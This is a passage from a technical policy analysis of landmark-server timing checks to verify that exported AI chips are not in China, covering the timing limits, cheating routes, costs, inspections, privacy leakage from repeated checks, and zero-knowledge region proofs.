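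A second adversary, with a copy of the key, would test the hardware instead of the timing. Gill and colleagues considered a similar case, in which a cloud customer puts a secret key in its virtual machine to authenticate the measurements. They argued that it would be impractical for a dishonest provider to keep a copy of the machine in the false location just to answer challenges. That argument doesn't apply to smuggled chips, because an ordinary computer could answer with the copied key while the expensive accelerator worked somewhere else.

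Tests on real accelerators would also show how much signing times vary, and therefore how much time a verifier could safely subtract for signing.

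## Landmark-server schemes for AI chips, from 2024

In 2024, IAPS published Brass and Aarne's proposal for locating AI chips with landmark servers. They distinguished finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world from confirming that a chip is not in a restricted country. They expected skilled cheats to sometimes defeat the first kind of check. The second needs only an upper limit on the chip's distance from a server, and they thought it was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

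### Brass and Aarne's scheme

The proposal leaves much of the protocol open, but a check would run roughly as follows:

1. A central registry records each chip's identity, its buyer, and the site or country where the buyer has installed it.
2. A landmark near the declared location times the chip's signed reply to a fresh challenge and checks that the signature belongs to the registered chip.
3. The landmark compares the RTT with a cutoff that depends on the distance to the nearest restricted territory.
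4. If the reply is too slow or never arrives, the regulator investigates.

For a coarse location claim, the registry only needs to list the chip's country. The cutoff depends on the landmark's location, so the landmark can calculate it without the chip's address.

Brass and Aarne also discuss stronger responses to a failed check. A chip could slow its connections to other chips until its owner explains the failure, or it could shut down, which they call region locking. With automatic shutdown, a smuggler who ignored the checks would lose the use of the chip, but a landmark outage could also shut down chips in a compliant data center.

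Brass and Aarne expected chip makers to need only a firmware update, because Nvidia and AMD chips already contain security processors that could probably hold the key and sign challenges. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who used to write firmware at Intel, didn't think the update would be much work, according to AI Frontiers. Brass and Aarne would also like the chip to keep accurate time, but accept that the landmark's clock could be enough.

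### The later implementation outline

A later outline from IAPS, informed by interviews with seven professors, describes how the parts would work together. The operator first opens its firewall to the landmarks, and the chip makes an encrypted connection to one of them. That landmark passes the chip's network address to others near the claimed location. Each of these landmarks sends the chip about 20 pings in a row and keeps the shortest round-trip time. The landmarks convert their times into distances, sign the results and combine them into a region where the chip could be.

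Most GPUs can't run this exchange alone, so the server's main processor, the CPU, does it for them. The outline allows the CPU only to pass on messages that the GPU has signed. The GPU has to sign every timed message. If it signed only the opening message and the CPU answered the pings, an owner could keep the CPU in Hanoi and the GPU in China. The GPU's signature would arrive late, but the delay would go unnoticed because only the pings would be timed. Some newer chips put the CPU and GPU together, which limits how far apart an owner can move them.

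The outline's method of converting delay to distance is also weaker than the fiber-speed bound. The landmarks measure delays to each other and fit a curve that about 95% of the measurements fall below. A chip with an unusually direct connection could therefore look closer than it is, as in the Busan example. IAPS estimates that leasing a fiber between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which the owner of a large cluster could probably afford. Calculating distance at fiber speed removes the advantage of a leased line.

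Under the outline, the verifier would flag a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days, to prevent false accusations. The verifier loses little by waiting if the cutoff is strict. One fast reply proves that the chip was within range at that moment, so an honest operator with a congested line can keep trying, while a chip in China can't meet the cutoff however many times it tries.

### The timing budget

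Suppose the landmark is *s* kilometers from the nearest prohibited territory and *d* kilometers from the chip. At fiber speed, the cutoff is *s*/100 milliseconds, and a signal needs at least *d*/100 milliseconds to reach the chip and return. This leaves

(*s* − *d*) / 100 milliseconds

for indirect cables, routers, the host computer and the signature. Adding landmarks can help only up to a point, because *s* can't exceed *d* by more than the chip's own distance from the prohibited territory. If a chip is 135 km from a border, it has at most 1.35 ms to spare, wherever the landmarks are.

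Each millisecond that the server takes to produce a reply adds 100 km to the radius of the landmark's circle at fiber speed, or 150 km at vacuum speed. Nvidia's usual attestation process is much too slow for this measurement. It can include a fresh challenge, since the tool in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* takes a new 32-byte number for each check, but the full process also verifies the GPU's software. The *confidential compute attestation guide* from the cloud company io.net gives a normal time of 45–60 seconds for the first run and at least 30 seconds after that. A 30-second delay would add 3 million km to the radius at fiber speed.

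The signature alone should take far less time, but even a few milliseconds can matter near a border. One solution is to finish the slow work before the clock starts:

1. The GPU signs a message that proves its identity, and it agrees on a temporary secret key with the landmark. Nobody times this step.
2. The landmark sends a random number and starts its clock.
3. The GPU uses the temporary key and the number to calculate a short code, which it sends back. An ordinary processor can calculate such a code in microseconds.
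4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the code, then repeats the exchange with new numbers.

Hancke and Kuhn's contactless cards worked in a similar way. As with the cards, the temporary key has to stay inside the device, because if the host computer could read it, the owner could send it to an accomplice beside the landmark. The encrypted connection in the IAPS outline could supply this key if the connection ended inside the GPU rather than on the CPU.

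If a GPU can't protect a temporary key, the verifier could time the signature and subtract the shortest time any chip of that model needs to sign. Subtracting the average would be unsafe, because an owner with a faster chip could use the difference to hide extra distance.

### The H100 prototype

Transformer reports a successful demonstration of a landmark check on Nvidia H100s. The landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a service for running programs in Google's data centers. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill of the same name, also refers to working H100 prototypes and states that timing can locate a chip to within about 50 miles.

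None of these accounts gives the measured delays or identifies which part of the server replied. If the CPU produced the replies, the demonstration measured the distance to the CPU. The accounts also describe no tests with a dishonest owner, a relay or a stolen key.

An upper bound of 50 miles (80 km) on a chip's distance from a landmark requires a complete reply within 0.8 ms at fiber speed. That may be possible for a chip in the same city as the landmark, but a single landmark can't establish this bound for a chip a few hundred kilometers away, however quickly the chip signs. A calibrated estimate could be that precise over longer distances, but a cheat could exploit the calibration.

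The prototype provides good evidence that existing H100s could take part in a landmark check without new hardware, but much less evidence about whether the check is secure. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify protecting the chip's private key as the main security issue for this kind of check. Tee and Happel doubt that current chips protect the key well enough against an owner with a laboratory.

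Using Google's servers as landmarks is cheap, but the verifier has to trust Google about where the servers are, and the method may be less precise. The IAPS outline prefers data centers that connect directly to the chip owners' internet providers, because traffic over a cloud company's private network can take longer.

### A chip in Johor and a chip near Hanoi

A chip near Kulai, in the Malaysian state of Johor, would be about 50 km from a landmark in central Singapore. The nearest part of China, apart from the reefs it occupies in the South China Sea, is Hainan, about 1,950 km from the landmark.

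A second chip is 20 km from a landmark in central Hanoi. The Chinese border near the Vietnamese city of Lang Son is only about 135 km from that landmark.

The distances in the table are approximate. The delays are invented, based on cables twice as long as the straight-line distance, 0.5 ms for the routers and host computer, and either 2 ms for the GPU to sign a challenge or 0.05 ms for it to calculate a short code.

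| | Johor chip, Singapore landmark | Hanoi chip, Hanoi landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark's distance from China | 1,950 km | 135 km |
| Cutoff at fiber speed | 19.5 ms | 1.35 ms |
| Cutoff at vacuum speed | 13 ms | 0.9 ms |
| RTT with a signature | 3.5 ms | 2.9 ms |
| RTT with a short code | 1.55 ms | 0.95 ms |

The Johor chip passes easily, even with the slow signature and the vacuum-speed cutoff, which give its circle a radius of 525 km. Even the Chinese-occupied reefs are well outside that circle, at around 1,300 km from Singapore.

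The Singapore landmark can't show that the chip is in Malaysia, because every circle around the landmark includes part of Singapore, however fast the reply. The larger circles also include part of Indonesia. This ambiguity helps the operator's privacy if the claim is "not in China", but it is a problem if the chip's license covers Malaysia and not Singapore.

The verifier would need a landmark in Malaysia to prove that the chip is there. Kulai is about 30 km from Singapore, so a landmark in Kulai would have to get its reply within 0.3 ms, the round-trip time at fiber speed, to rule out Singapore. The routers and host computer in this example take 0.5 ms, so the honest operator would fail and need another kind of proof, such as an inspection.

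For a chip near Hanoi, even the weaker claim "not in China" is difficult to prove. With the slow signature, the chip would fail even if it were in the same building as the landmark. With the short code, it meets the cutoff based on fiber speed but misses the one based on vacuum speed by 0.05 ms.

Signals travel faster through air than through fiber, which matters more near Hanoi than it did for the chip in Shanghai that claimed to be in Japan. IAPS doubted that a cheater could beat fiber over such long distances, partly because converting signals between fiber and radio takes time. But a microwave link covering the 135 km from Hanoi to the border is much more practical. A signal could make that round trip through the air in 0.9 ms, leaving 0.45 ms for the GPU and other equipment before the fiber-speed cutoff. The assumption that signals travel no faster than they do in fiber is therefore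 weakest near borders, where the verifier has the least room for error.

Moving the landmark next to the Hanoi chip would cut the delay by up to 0.4 ms and let the chip pass even if the check assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. But a landmark in the same building or on the same street would also reveal the chip's address. The operator may have to choose between failing the check and revealing the site.

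### How many landmarks

Brass and Aarne count a place as covered if it is farther from the nearest restricted location than the maximum distance implied by the reply delay. That maximum is a distance from the landmark, so the verifier has to measure the distance to the restricted location from the landmark too, not from the chip. A landmark in São Paulo is about 14,000 km from China, so the verifier could accept replies as slow as 140 ms at fiber speed. Chips almost anywhere in Brazil could probably reply in that time over an ordinary connection. Around Hanoi, which is much closer to China, one landmark covers little more than the city and its surroundings.

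For this reason, Brass and Aarne would use only a few landmarks each for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, but they expect to need one for each major city or subregion in East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia. They estimate that several dozen in total would be enough.

Other estimates are higher because they assume a more precise location is needed. AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. The IAPS outline cites two studies that located machines to within about 100 km, one using 80 landmarks in Europe and the other using 450 in the United States. A verifier that only wants to rule out China doesn't need to know where in the United States a chip is, so it could use fewer landmarks. This would also reveal less about honest operators' sites.

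Several dozen landmarks may still be too few if some are dishonest or broken. IAPS cites a 2021 study in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved a machine's estimated location by about 700 km. Tolerating one dishonest landmark takes three landmarks, and near Hanoi all three would have to be close to the chip and far enough from the border. Running them in different companies' data centers would make it harder to compromise them together.

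*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes tamper-resistant security hardware for AI chips, suggests that one protected device could act as a landmark for another. This could provide many landmarks at little cost. But the verifier would first have to establish where those devices were, and an owner who secretly moved one could mislead the verifier about every chip that device timed.

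### What the landmarks would cost

Brass and Aarne thought a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They tentatively estimated that each landmark would cost $1,500–$3,000 to set up and $2,000–$6,500 a year to run. At those prices, 48 landmarks would cost between $360,000 and $1.08 million over three years.

Avellar and Grunewald give much higher figures of under $1 million to develop the firmware, plus $2.5–$12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They credit a report by Brass and Aarne, but the landmark figure does not appear in it. The figure matches an IAPS estimate that Transformer reported, of 100–500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each.

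The estimates differ in the number of landmarks and the price of each. Even 500 landmarks would cost only $1–$3.25 million a year to run at Brass and Aarne's prices. Renting servers from cloud companies, as in the H100 demonstration, could reduce the initial cost.

Both cost estimates are small compared with the value of the smuggled chips. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5–$7 billion to China in 2024. The highest landmark figure, $12.5 million, is about 0.2% of that. Investigating failed checks would add to the cost, possibly substantially if tight cutoffs near borders caused many honest operators to fail.

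### Inspections and return requests

Avellar and Grunewald compared landmark checks with other ways to verify a chip's location that BIS, exporters or auditors could introduce within about a year.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspections | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, only during setup |
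| Video walkthroughs led by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Landmark checks | Novel | High | Not invasive |

The high rating for landmark checks seems generous, because nobody has yet tried to defeat one on a real AI chip. "Not invasive" is fair in that nobody enters the building, but it leaves out what the landmarks' operators learn from the delays.

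Inspections also have weaknesses. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, which relied on replica servers, a defendant also posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors, on arrival, compare the credentials of the company's representatives with those it submitted in advance, look for tampered labels, and check that the equipment works. They also suggest using serial numbers to screen the chips and attestation to confirm their identity.

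A non-working replica can't sign a challenge, but a replica with a network connection could forward the challenge to the real chip in China, so the inspector should also time the reply. The delay from relaying the challenge to another country would be easier to detect with the inspector's clock a few meters from the server than over the internet.

With random return requests, inspectors don't need to travel. BIS would choose serial numbers from a registry, and the owners would have 24–48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office in the region. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would cause little disruption, because data centers already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year.

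A small sample could expose a large smuggling operation. If 5% of a company's chips were in China, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But a smuggler might be able to fly a sampled chip back from Shenzhen before the deadline. A shorter deadline would make this harder, but it would also be harder for honest owners to meet.

Scher and Thiergart point out that inspections could begin immediately but require access to the data center, while on-chip checks need better security but may reveal only a chip's general location. Avellar and Grunewald would combine the two, running landmark checks continuously and following up anything suspicious with video or on-site inspections. This would work well in Johor if the claim is "not in China", since chips that are really there should rarely fail the check. Near Hanoi, more chips would fail despite being where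 they are claimed to be, which would mean more inspections and less privacy.

### When a chip does not answer

According to Transformer, investigations have found that chip smuggling typically happens in transit, when a chip is switched off and can't respond to a landmark server. A landmark check therefore can't detect the diversion itself, only that the chip never came online where it was supposed to. For this to work, the regulator must set a deadline for the first check, perhaps 60 days after delivery, and require an explanation from the owner if the chip misses it.

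Installed chips can also stop responding for legitimate reasons, such as a power failure, maintenance or a fault. At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, about 4,500 in a million chips would fail permanently each year, or 12 a day. The IAPS outline would require owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning. A smuggler could falsely report a diverted chip as broken, so it would make sense to require owners to return broken chips, much as they would under a random return request.

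A passed check also becomes weaker evidence of a chip's location over time, because the owner can move the chip afterwards. If checks happened on the same day each month, a smuggler could in principle bring chips back to the permitted country for each one. Short intervals and unpredictable dates would make that impractical for a large cluster.

Some data centers are deliberately cut off from the internet and cannot respond to a landmark server. CAIS Action Fund notes that the Chip Security Act would let such sites use on-site audits or inventories instead. These checks would show that the chips were there, but whoever carried them out would learn the address.

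## How repeated coarse checks reveal the site

An on-site audit reveals a data center's address immediately. Landmark checks require no site visit, but they are repeated for years, and an operator willing to disclose "in Malaysia" once may disclose much more by answering every month. How much more depends on which questions the verifier asks and what else it can observe.

### Nineteen answers

Malaysia covers about 330,000 km². To someone who knows only that a chip is in Malaysia, and considers every square kilometer equally likely, there are 330,000 places it could be. A well-chosen yes/no question splits them in half. The information in such an answer is one bit, so narrowing the country to a single square kilometer takes

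log₂(330,000) ≈ 18.3 bits

or 19 answers.

Most questions are less efficient. The state of Penang covers roughly 1,000 km², so learning that the chip is not there rules out 0.3% of the country and gives about 0.004 bits, while learning that it is there gives 8.4 bits. If the chip stays where it is and the verifier is told only "in Malaysia" each time, repeating the question reveals nothing more about the site, even after a hundred answers.

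In practice, not every square kilometer is equally likely, because an AI data center needs a lot of power and good network connections. If the verifier has a list of 60 candidate data centers, six yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one, since they can distinguish 2⁶ = 64 possibilities. If the operator has only one known data center in Malaysia, the answer "in Malaysia" already identifies it.

Coarse checks can together narrow down a chip's site even if nobody is trying to find it. Suppose an export license requires the claim that a chip is in Malaysia, one landmark company certifies that it is within 300 km of Kuala Lumpur, and another certifies that it is within 100 km of Singapore. Each statement covers a large area, but together they place the chip within several thousand square kilometers of southern Johor.

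Better cryptography doesn't prevent this, because the answers themselves reveal the site. *Spatial Discretization for Fine-Grain Zone Checks with STARKs* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies zero-knowledge proofs that a hidden point lies inside or outside chosen zones. Its test area, a 2 km square in Beijing, contains 1,052 zones, including buildings, parks and roads. A prover that answered for every zone would reveal its position quite precisely, even if each proof revealed nothing beyond its answer. Lee and colleagues leave analyzing privacy leakage to future work.

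### How researchers found dating-app users

Social networks and dating apps have already tried to show which users are nearby without revealing their locations. In *Where's Wally?*, Polakis, Argyros and colleagues (2015) examined ten of these services and attacked four, using test accounts whose true locations they knew.

The simplest kind of service reports only whether a user is within some distance *r* of the person asking. An attacker can move this circle by giving a false position for themselves. If they place its edge so that it cuts the remaining area roughly in half, each answer rules out about half the possibilities. Once the attacker has the user inside one circle, the number of further questions grows only with the logarithm of *r*, so doubling the radius adds about two questions.

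Rounding the distance doesn't help much. If an app rounds up to the next half mile, its answer changes from 0.5 to 1.0 exactly half a mile from the user, which gives the attacker another circle with a sharp edge.

| Service | What it revealed | Average queries per target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Distance, rounded to half a mile or more | 20.5 | Always within 5 m |
| Swarm | Distance in 30 m steps, with some randomness | 55.9 | 95% within 16 m |
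| Grindr | Only the order of nearby users, for those with distance hidden | 58 | 98% within 19 m |
| Skout | Distance rounded to half a mile, with random errors | 1,400 | 37.4 m away on average |

For Grindr, the researchers placed a second account at a chosen distance and checked whether the target came before or after it in the list. They started with an area 600 m in radius, so the 58 queries don't include those needed to find the right part of the city.

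The problem persisted. *Swipe Left for Identity Theft*, by Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues, analyzed 15 location-based dating apps. TechRadar's *Privacy flaw in top dating apps could have revealed user location* reports that the team could locate users of six apps to within 2 m by noting where those users went out of range. In *The Illusion of Privacy*, Bukhteyev (2024) located users of the Hornet app to within 10 m, even when they had switched off the distance display. Hornet's developers then made changes that reduced this accuracy.

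A landmark check with a cutoff also tests whether the chip is inside a circle around the landmark. Lowering the cutoff from 3 ms to 2 ms shrinks the circle's radius from 300 km to 200 km at fiber speed, and using another landmark moves its center. A stalker can move the center by faking a position, while a verifier needs servers in different places, which it can rent. BIS may have no interest in searching for the building this way, but if the rules let the verifier choose new landmarks and cutoffs whenever it likes, it can do so, and the operator can't easily tell a search from ordinary maintenance of the scheme.

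### What a hundred pings add

The landmark doesn't need to search if it keeps the reply times, because each time gives a distance directly. Keeping the fastest of many pings removes most of the random delay.

In an idealized model, the cable runs straight from landmark to chip, the chip answers instantly, and each ping has an independent, exponentially distributed random delay with a mean of 2 ms. At fiber speed, a distance estimated from one ping is 200 km too long on average. The excess delay of the fastest of *n* pings averages 2/*n* ms, which is 0.1 ms (10 km) for the 20 pings in the IAPS outline and 0.02 ms (2 km) for 100 pings.

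If the fastest of 100 pings gives a distance of 50 km, there is a 95% chance that the chip is between 44 and 50 km from the landmark. That ring covers about 1,800 km², or 0.5% of Malaysia's area. A second landmark in a different direction would reduce it to two patches of a few dozen square kilometers each. The verdict from the same pings, "not in China", would reveal almost nothing to someone who already knew the chip was in Malaysia.

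Real cable routes are indirect, which makes the measurement less informative. If the cable takes 90 km to cover a straight-line distance of 50 km, the fastest of 100 pings will give a distance of about 92 km, and more pings will only bring the figure closer to 90. The chip must be within 92 km of the landmark, but it could be 50 km away or 85. The ring of possible locations therefore becomes a disk of about 27,000 km². Signing time has a similar effect, although subtracting one landmark's reading from another's cancels any part that is the same in both.

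But detours are a weak defense because they tend to stay the same from day to day. A landmark company that knows the local cables, or has already timed a machine in the same town, can correct for them. If it has a list of 60 candidate sites, it can measure the delay to each site's network and look for the one that matches the chip's, as GeoPing did with university servers, without calculating a distance.

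### Finding the site without geometry

A chip that replies over the internet also reveals an IP address, which often places a fixed connection within a few kilometers. The route its traffic takes can identify the network company and sometimes the last city before the data center. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests cross-checking the timings against network details from internet providers and chip users' reports of which provider they use. If regulators worry about signals that travel faster than fiber, IAPS suggests looking at providers' logs and asking the companies that run internet exchange points to help establish a packet's exact path. These measures would make cheating harder, but they would give the verifier or its partners records that lead to the building.

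The choice of landmark also reveals information about the site. An operator that can choose will usually pick the landmark that replies fastest, which is probably nearby. If ten landmarks serve equal numbers of chips in a country, the choice reveals log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. Sending every operator in the country to the same landmark removes this clue, but operators farther from it will get slower replies.

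Failures may be the hardest clue to hide. When a storm cuts power to part of Johor, the chips there miss their checks. If a regional power cut affects one in ten of the 60 candidate sites and a chip goes silent at exactly that time, about six sites fit. If the chip also goes silent during a second, unrelated power cut of the same size, the expected number of sites besides the chip's own that fit both is 59 × 0.01, or about 0.6. Backup power would prevent many of these matches, but maintenance dates, broken cables and network changes can provide others.

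Research on mobile-phone records shows that few such coincidences may be needed. In 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues studied points in people's phone records, each consisting of a place and a time. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* reports that four points were enough to tell the vast majority of people apart, and *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* puts the figure at 95%. A larger population offers only limited protection. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* estimates that four points would still single out at least 73% of people in a population of 20 million, and five points at least 90%.

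Because a data center stays in one place, the record that could identify it is the list of times when its chips responded slowly, didn't respond or were replaced, rather than a trail of locations. Removing the operator's name wouldn't make this record anonymous, because someone could compare those times with a list of local power cuts.

### Adding noise to a location

An app can also disclose a location with a deliberate random error. Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, defined precisely how much privacy this gives. Let *K*(*x*)(*Z*) be the probability that somebody at location *x* reports a location in the area *Z*. The method satisfies ε-geo-indistinguishability if, for every pair of possible locations *x* and *x*′ and every area *Z*,

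*K*(*x*)(*Z*) ≤ e^(ε × *d*(*x*, *x*′)) × *K*(*x*′)(*Z*)

where *d*(*x*, *x*′) is the distance between the two locations. When *x* and *x*′ are close together, any report is almost as likely to come from one as from the other. The difference may grow with distance, so a report can hide which street in Paris somebody is on while making it clear that they aren't in London.

Andrés and colleagues achieve this by drawing the false location from a bell-like distribution around the true one, with density

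(ε² / 2π) × e^(−ε × distance)

Suppose an operator wants any report to be at most twice as likely from its own site as from another site 50 km away. It then needs ε = ln(2)/50, or about 0.014 per kilometer. The reported location will be wrong by an average of 2/ε, or about 144 km.

The guarantee weakens with every independent report. After *n* reports from the same place, it holds only with *n*ε in place of ε. In the example, the factor of two becomes 2³⁰, or more than a billion, after 30 reports. Someone who averaged a year of daily reports would typically locate the site to within about 8 km. An operator can prevent this by drawing the random error once and reusing it, since the site doesn't move.

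The definition also doesn't protect against an observer who combines a report with what they already know, as Andrés and colleagues explain. If the observer knows that somebody is at an airport, a vague report that still places the person in Paris leaves only a few possible buildings. A list of known data centers narrows down a chip's location in the same way.

Noise poses a more basic problem for export controls. A random error of 144 km could easily move a chip's reported location from Johor to Singapore or Indonesia, and the verifier couldn't distinguish an honest error from a lie. This kind of noise can't replace verification, but it would suit a regulator that wanted to publish a map of chip locations after verifying them by other means.

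Random delays protect privacy even less. Skout added random errors to its answers, and Polakis and colleagues proved that the number of queries an attacker then needs grows at least with the square of the desired precision, so halving the error takes about four times as many. Delay can only be positive, so a landmark can use the fastest reply instead of an average. In the exponential model, doubling the number of pings is enough to halve the error.

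### Fixing the questions and limiting the answers

Facebook and Foursquare, the company behind Swarm, eventually adopted a defense that Polakis and colleagues recommended. The service divides the map into a fixed grid and treats every user as being at the center of their square. The answers an attacker gets depend only on the square, however many questions they ask. If a user is equally likely to be anywhere in the square, their average distance from its center is about 0.38 times the length of its side. For a square with the same area as Malaysia, that would be 220 km.

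Swarm already used a grid when Polakis and colleagues attacked it, but it also disclosed distances calculated from the user's true position, which made the grid useless. A chip scheme that certified only countries would repeat this mistake if it included the reply time in each certificate.

Fixed regions seem to be the most useful rule for chips. The license can name one region, and the verifier can ask only whether the chip is inside it. Regions used by different programs should be identical or nested. If they are nested, every chip that proves it is in the smaller region should have a reason to disclose that. Verifiers should also avoid redrawing regions without good reason, because combining a chip's old and new answers could narrow down its location.

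Limiting the number of questions helps less. Polakis and colleagues calculated that allowing one query every five minutes would lengthen their fastest attacks from a few seconds to 90–100 minutes. *Location Proximity Attacks against Mobile Targets* studies how much harder it is to find a victim who moves. But a data center stays in place for years, so an attacker allowed one new question a month could collect 19 answers in 19 months. A lifetime limit works better. Five yes/no answers that each halve the area leave about 10,000 km² of Malaysia, though that area may contain only two of 60 known data centers.

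Rounding the reply times protects the site only if the landmark does it after combining the pings. Suppose a chip's fastest possible reply takes 9 ms, and the landmark rounds each reply up to the next 5 ms. With the same exponential delays as before, 39% of replies will round to 10 ms. If the fastest possible reply took 9.5 ms, only 22% would. Somebody with a few hundred rounded readings could tell these cases apart, even though they represent a difference of only 50 km in the chip's distance from the landmark. Disclosing one rounded figure for the whole set would reveal much less, and disclosing only "passed" even less.

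An intermediary could do this by collecting the timings and giving BIS only the verdict. The operator would then have to trust the intermediary to keep the timings secret, and BIS would have to trust it to calculate honestly. Deleting the timings right after the check would limit what a later break-in or court order could expose, but it would also remove evidence that either side might want in a dispute. A region proof could show BIS that the calculation was done honestly, but not that the measurements used in it were genuine.

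Operators can hide the true timings even from the landmark by making every reply take the same total time. The chip near Kulai in Johor had an invented reply time of 1.55 ms to a landmark in Singapore. If its operator delayed each reply by 10.45 ms, the landmark would measure 12 ms, and other operators in much of Malaysia could pad their replies to the same total. At fiber speed, 12 ms limits the distance to 1,200 km, which still rules out Hainan, 1,950 km away. The verifier doesn't need to trust the device that holds the replies, because that device can only add delay.

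To keep the total constant, the operator has to know its own travel time and correct for changes in the route. It can't remove random delays that occur after the reply has left the building. It must also stop other people from timing its equipment, because even if the chip always appears to take 12 ms, a landmark that knows the chip's IP address may be able to ping a nearby router.

### What a relay costs

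A relay can hide that address from the landmark, which receives the relay's address instead. The messages the relay passes to the chip are encrypted, so the relay's operator can't tell which chip it is. If different companies run the relay and the landmark, they would have to combine their records to connect a chip's identity with its network address.

The relay can't make a false claim pass, but it makes an honest claim harder to prove because it lengthens the trip. A relay in Kuala Lumpur would lengthen the path between Kulai and Singapore from 50 km to about 580 km. If the cables were twice that length, and the relay added 0.5 ms and the other equipment 0.55 ms, the reply would take about 12.7 ms. That is still below the 19.5 ms cutoff for ruling out Hainan at fiber speed, and just below the stricter 13 ms cutoff at vacuum speed.

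The chip near Hanoi has little time to spare for a relay, because its reply takes 0.95 ms and the fiber-speed cutoff is 1.35 ms. Using a relay in Singapore, about 2,200 km away, would take at least 44 ms in fiber. Only a relay in or around Hanoi that adds less than 0.4 ms can help this chip.

Putting the relay beside the landmark avoids most of the detour. Its operator still has to hold back replies, because the landmark could otherwise subtract the short trip to the relay and estimate how far the chip is from there. To hide a chip among all possible sites within *r* kilometers of the landmark, the common reply time must be long enough for the farthest site and short enough to meet the cutoff. If cables are *k* times as long as the straight line, the equipment takes *t* milliseconds, and the cutoff is *T* milliseconds, then

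*r* ≤ 100 × (*T* − *t*) / *k*

The table uses the same invented figures as the Johor and Hanoi examples, with *k* = 2 and *t* = 0.55 ms, and adds 0.2 ms for each relay. It shows the largest radius within which the site could stay hidden.

| Relays beside the landmark | Singapore, fiber-speed cutoff | Singapore, vacuum-speed cutoff | Hanoi, fiber-speed cutoff | Hanoi, vacuum-speed cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
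| None | 950 km | 620 km | 40 km | 18 km |
| One | 940 km | 610 km | 30 km | 8 km |
| Two | 930 km | 600 km | 20 km | Check fails |

Around Singapore, relays have almost no drawback. A second relay, run by a third company, would make it harder for anyone to combine the records, and the site could still be anywhere in a very large area. In Hanoi, each relay removes a quarter or more of the remaining radius. With two relays, the chip 20 km from the landmark would only just pass at fiber speed, and no chip would pass at vacuum speed. Faster relays and straighter cables would improve these figures, but the hidden area around Hanoi could never extend beyond the 135 km between the landmark and the border.

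Relays also make smuggling harder for BIS to detect. If honest operators routinely use them, a proxy connection no longer looks suspicious, and careless smugglers who use them too will no longer show up with a Chinese address. BIS would then depend more on the timed check, which is reasonable in Johor but less so around Hanoi.

### Sites that anyone can see

Some of this effort would protect locations that are already public. Satellites can photograph large AI data centers, which have long halls, rows of cooling equipment and their own substations. Building permits, environmental filings and grid-connection records often give an address and a capacity, though how much of this is public varies by country.

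Large sites are much harder to hide than small ones. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and its share of the power for the server, network and cooling might double that. At 1.4 kW each, 100,000 chips would need about 140 MW, which is hard to connect to a power grid unnoticed. A thousand chips would need 1.4 MW and could fit into a rented hall in a building with many other tenants. Satellite images would show the building, but not whose chips are inside.

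Hiding a site therefore probably matters most to smaller operators, tenants in shared buildings, and government bodies that keep a sensitive system in an ordinary-looking place. It may also help a company that hasn't yet announced a new site. A large operator is more likely to want to hide which chips, and how many, are in each of its known buildings. That information can still be worth protecting from competitors, but because the list of buildings is short, very few answers would reveal it.

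An operator whose site is already well known may be better off disclosing it, especially near a border, where the chip may pass only with a landmark in the same building. A tenant with a thousand chips in an unmarked hall would gain the same advantage from disclosure, but would reveal a location that wasn't already known from satellite images and permits.

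## Zero-knowledge proofs that a signed position lies in a region

A chip operator may want to tell BIS only which country its chips are in, without asking BIS to trust an intermediary's calculation. A zero-knowledge region proof makes this possible if a trustworthy party has already measured each chip's position and signed the result. The operator keeps the signed position and sends BIS a short proof that it lies in, for example, Japan.

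### A signed position that stays hidden

Digital identity wallets already work in a similar way. Babel and Sedlmeir (2023), in *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs*, describe an issuer that signs facts about a person, a holder who keeps the signed record on a phone, and a verifier that asks for proof of particular facts. Their design can also test whether signed coordinates lie inside a polygon, which is close to what a chip scheme needs. For a chip, the steps would be:

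1. A trusted source signs a record of the chip's identity, its position and the time.
2. The operator sends BIS a commitment to the record.
3. The operator proves that the committed record carries a valid signature from the trusted source and that the position in it is inside a published region.

The commitment lets the operator prove other things about the same record later, or open it to an auditor in a dispute. The commitment has to include a long random number. Otherwise, BIS could calculate the commitment for each of 60 known data centers and see which one matched.

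The operator also has to hide the signature. Babel and Sedlmeir point out that a signature is a unique number, so anyone who shows the same one repeatedly can be tracked by it. If BIS saw the signature on a chip's record, the company that issued the signature could look up the signed position.

*Blockchain Based Zero-Knowledge Proof of Location in IoT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses Wi-Fi access points and similar short-range devices as the trusted source. An access point issues a location certificate to a nearby user, who later chooses among four levels of disclosure. These range from revealing only that the user was somewhere in the covered area to revealing the exact position, time and identity. An export check needs a different combination, which reveals the chip's identity and the time but hides its position.

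### What the proof guarantees

For a region proof, completeness means that an operator with a genuine signed record of a position in Japan can always convince BIS. Soundness means that an operator without one almost certainly can't. Zero knowledge means that BIS learns nothing about the position except that it is in Japan.

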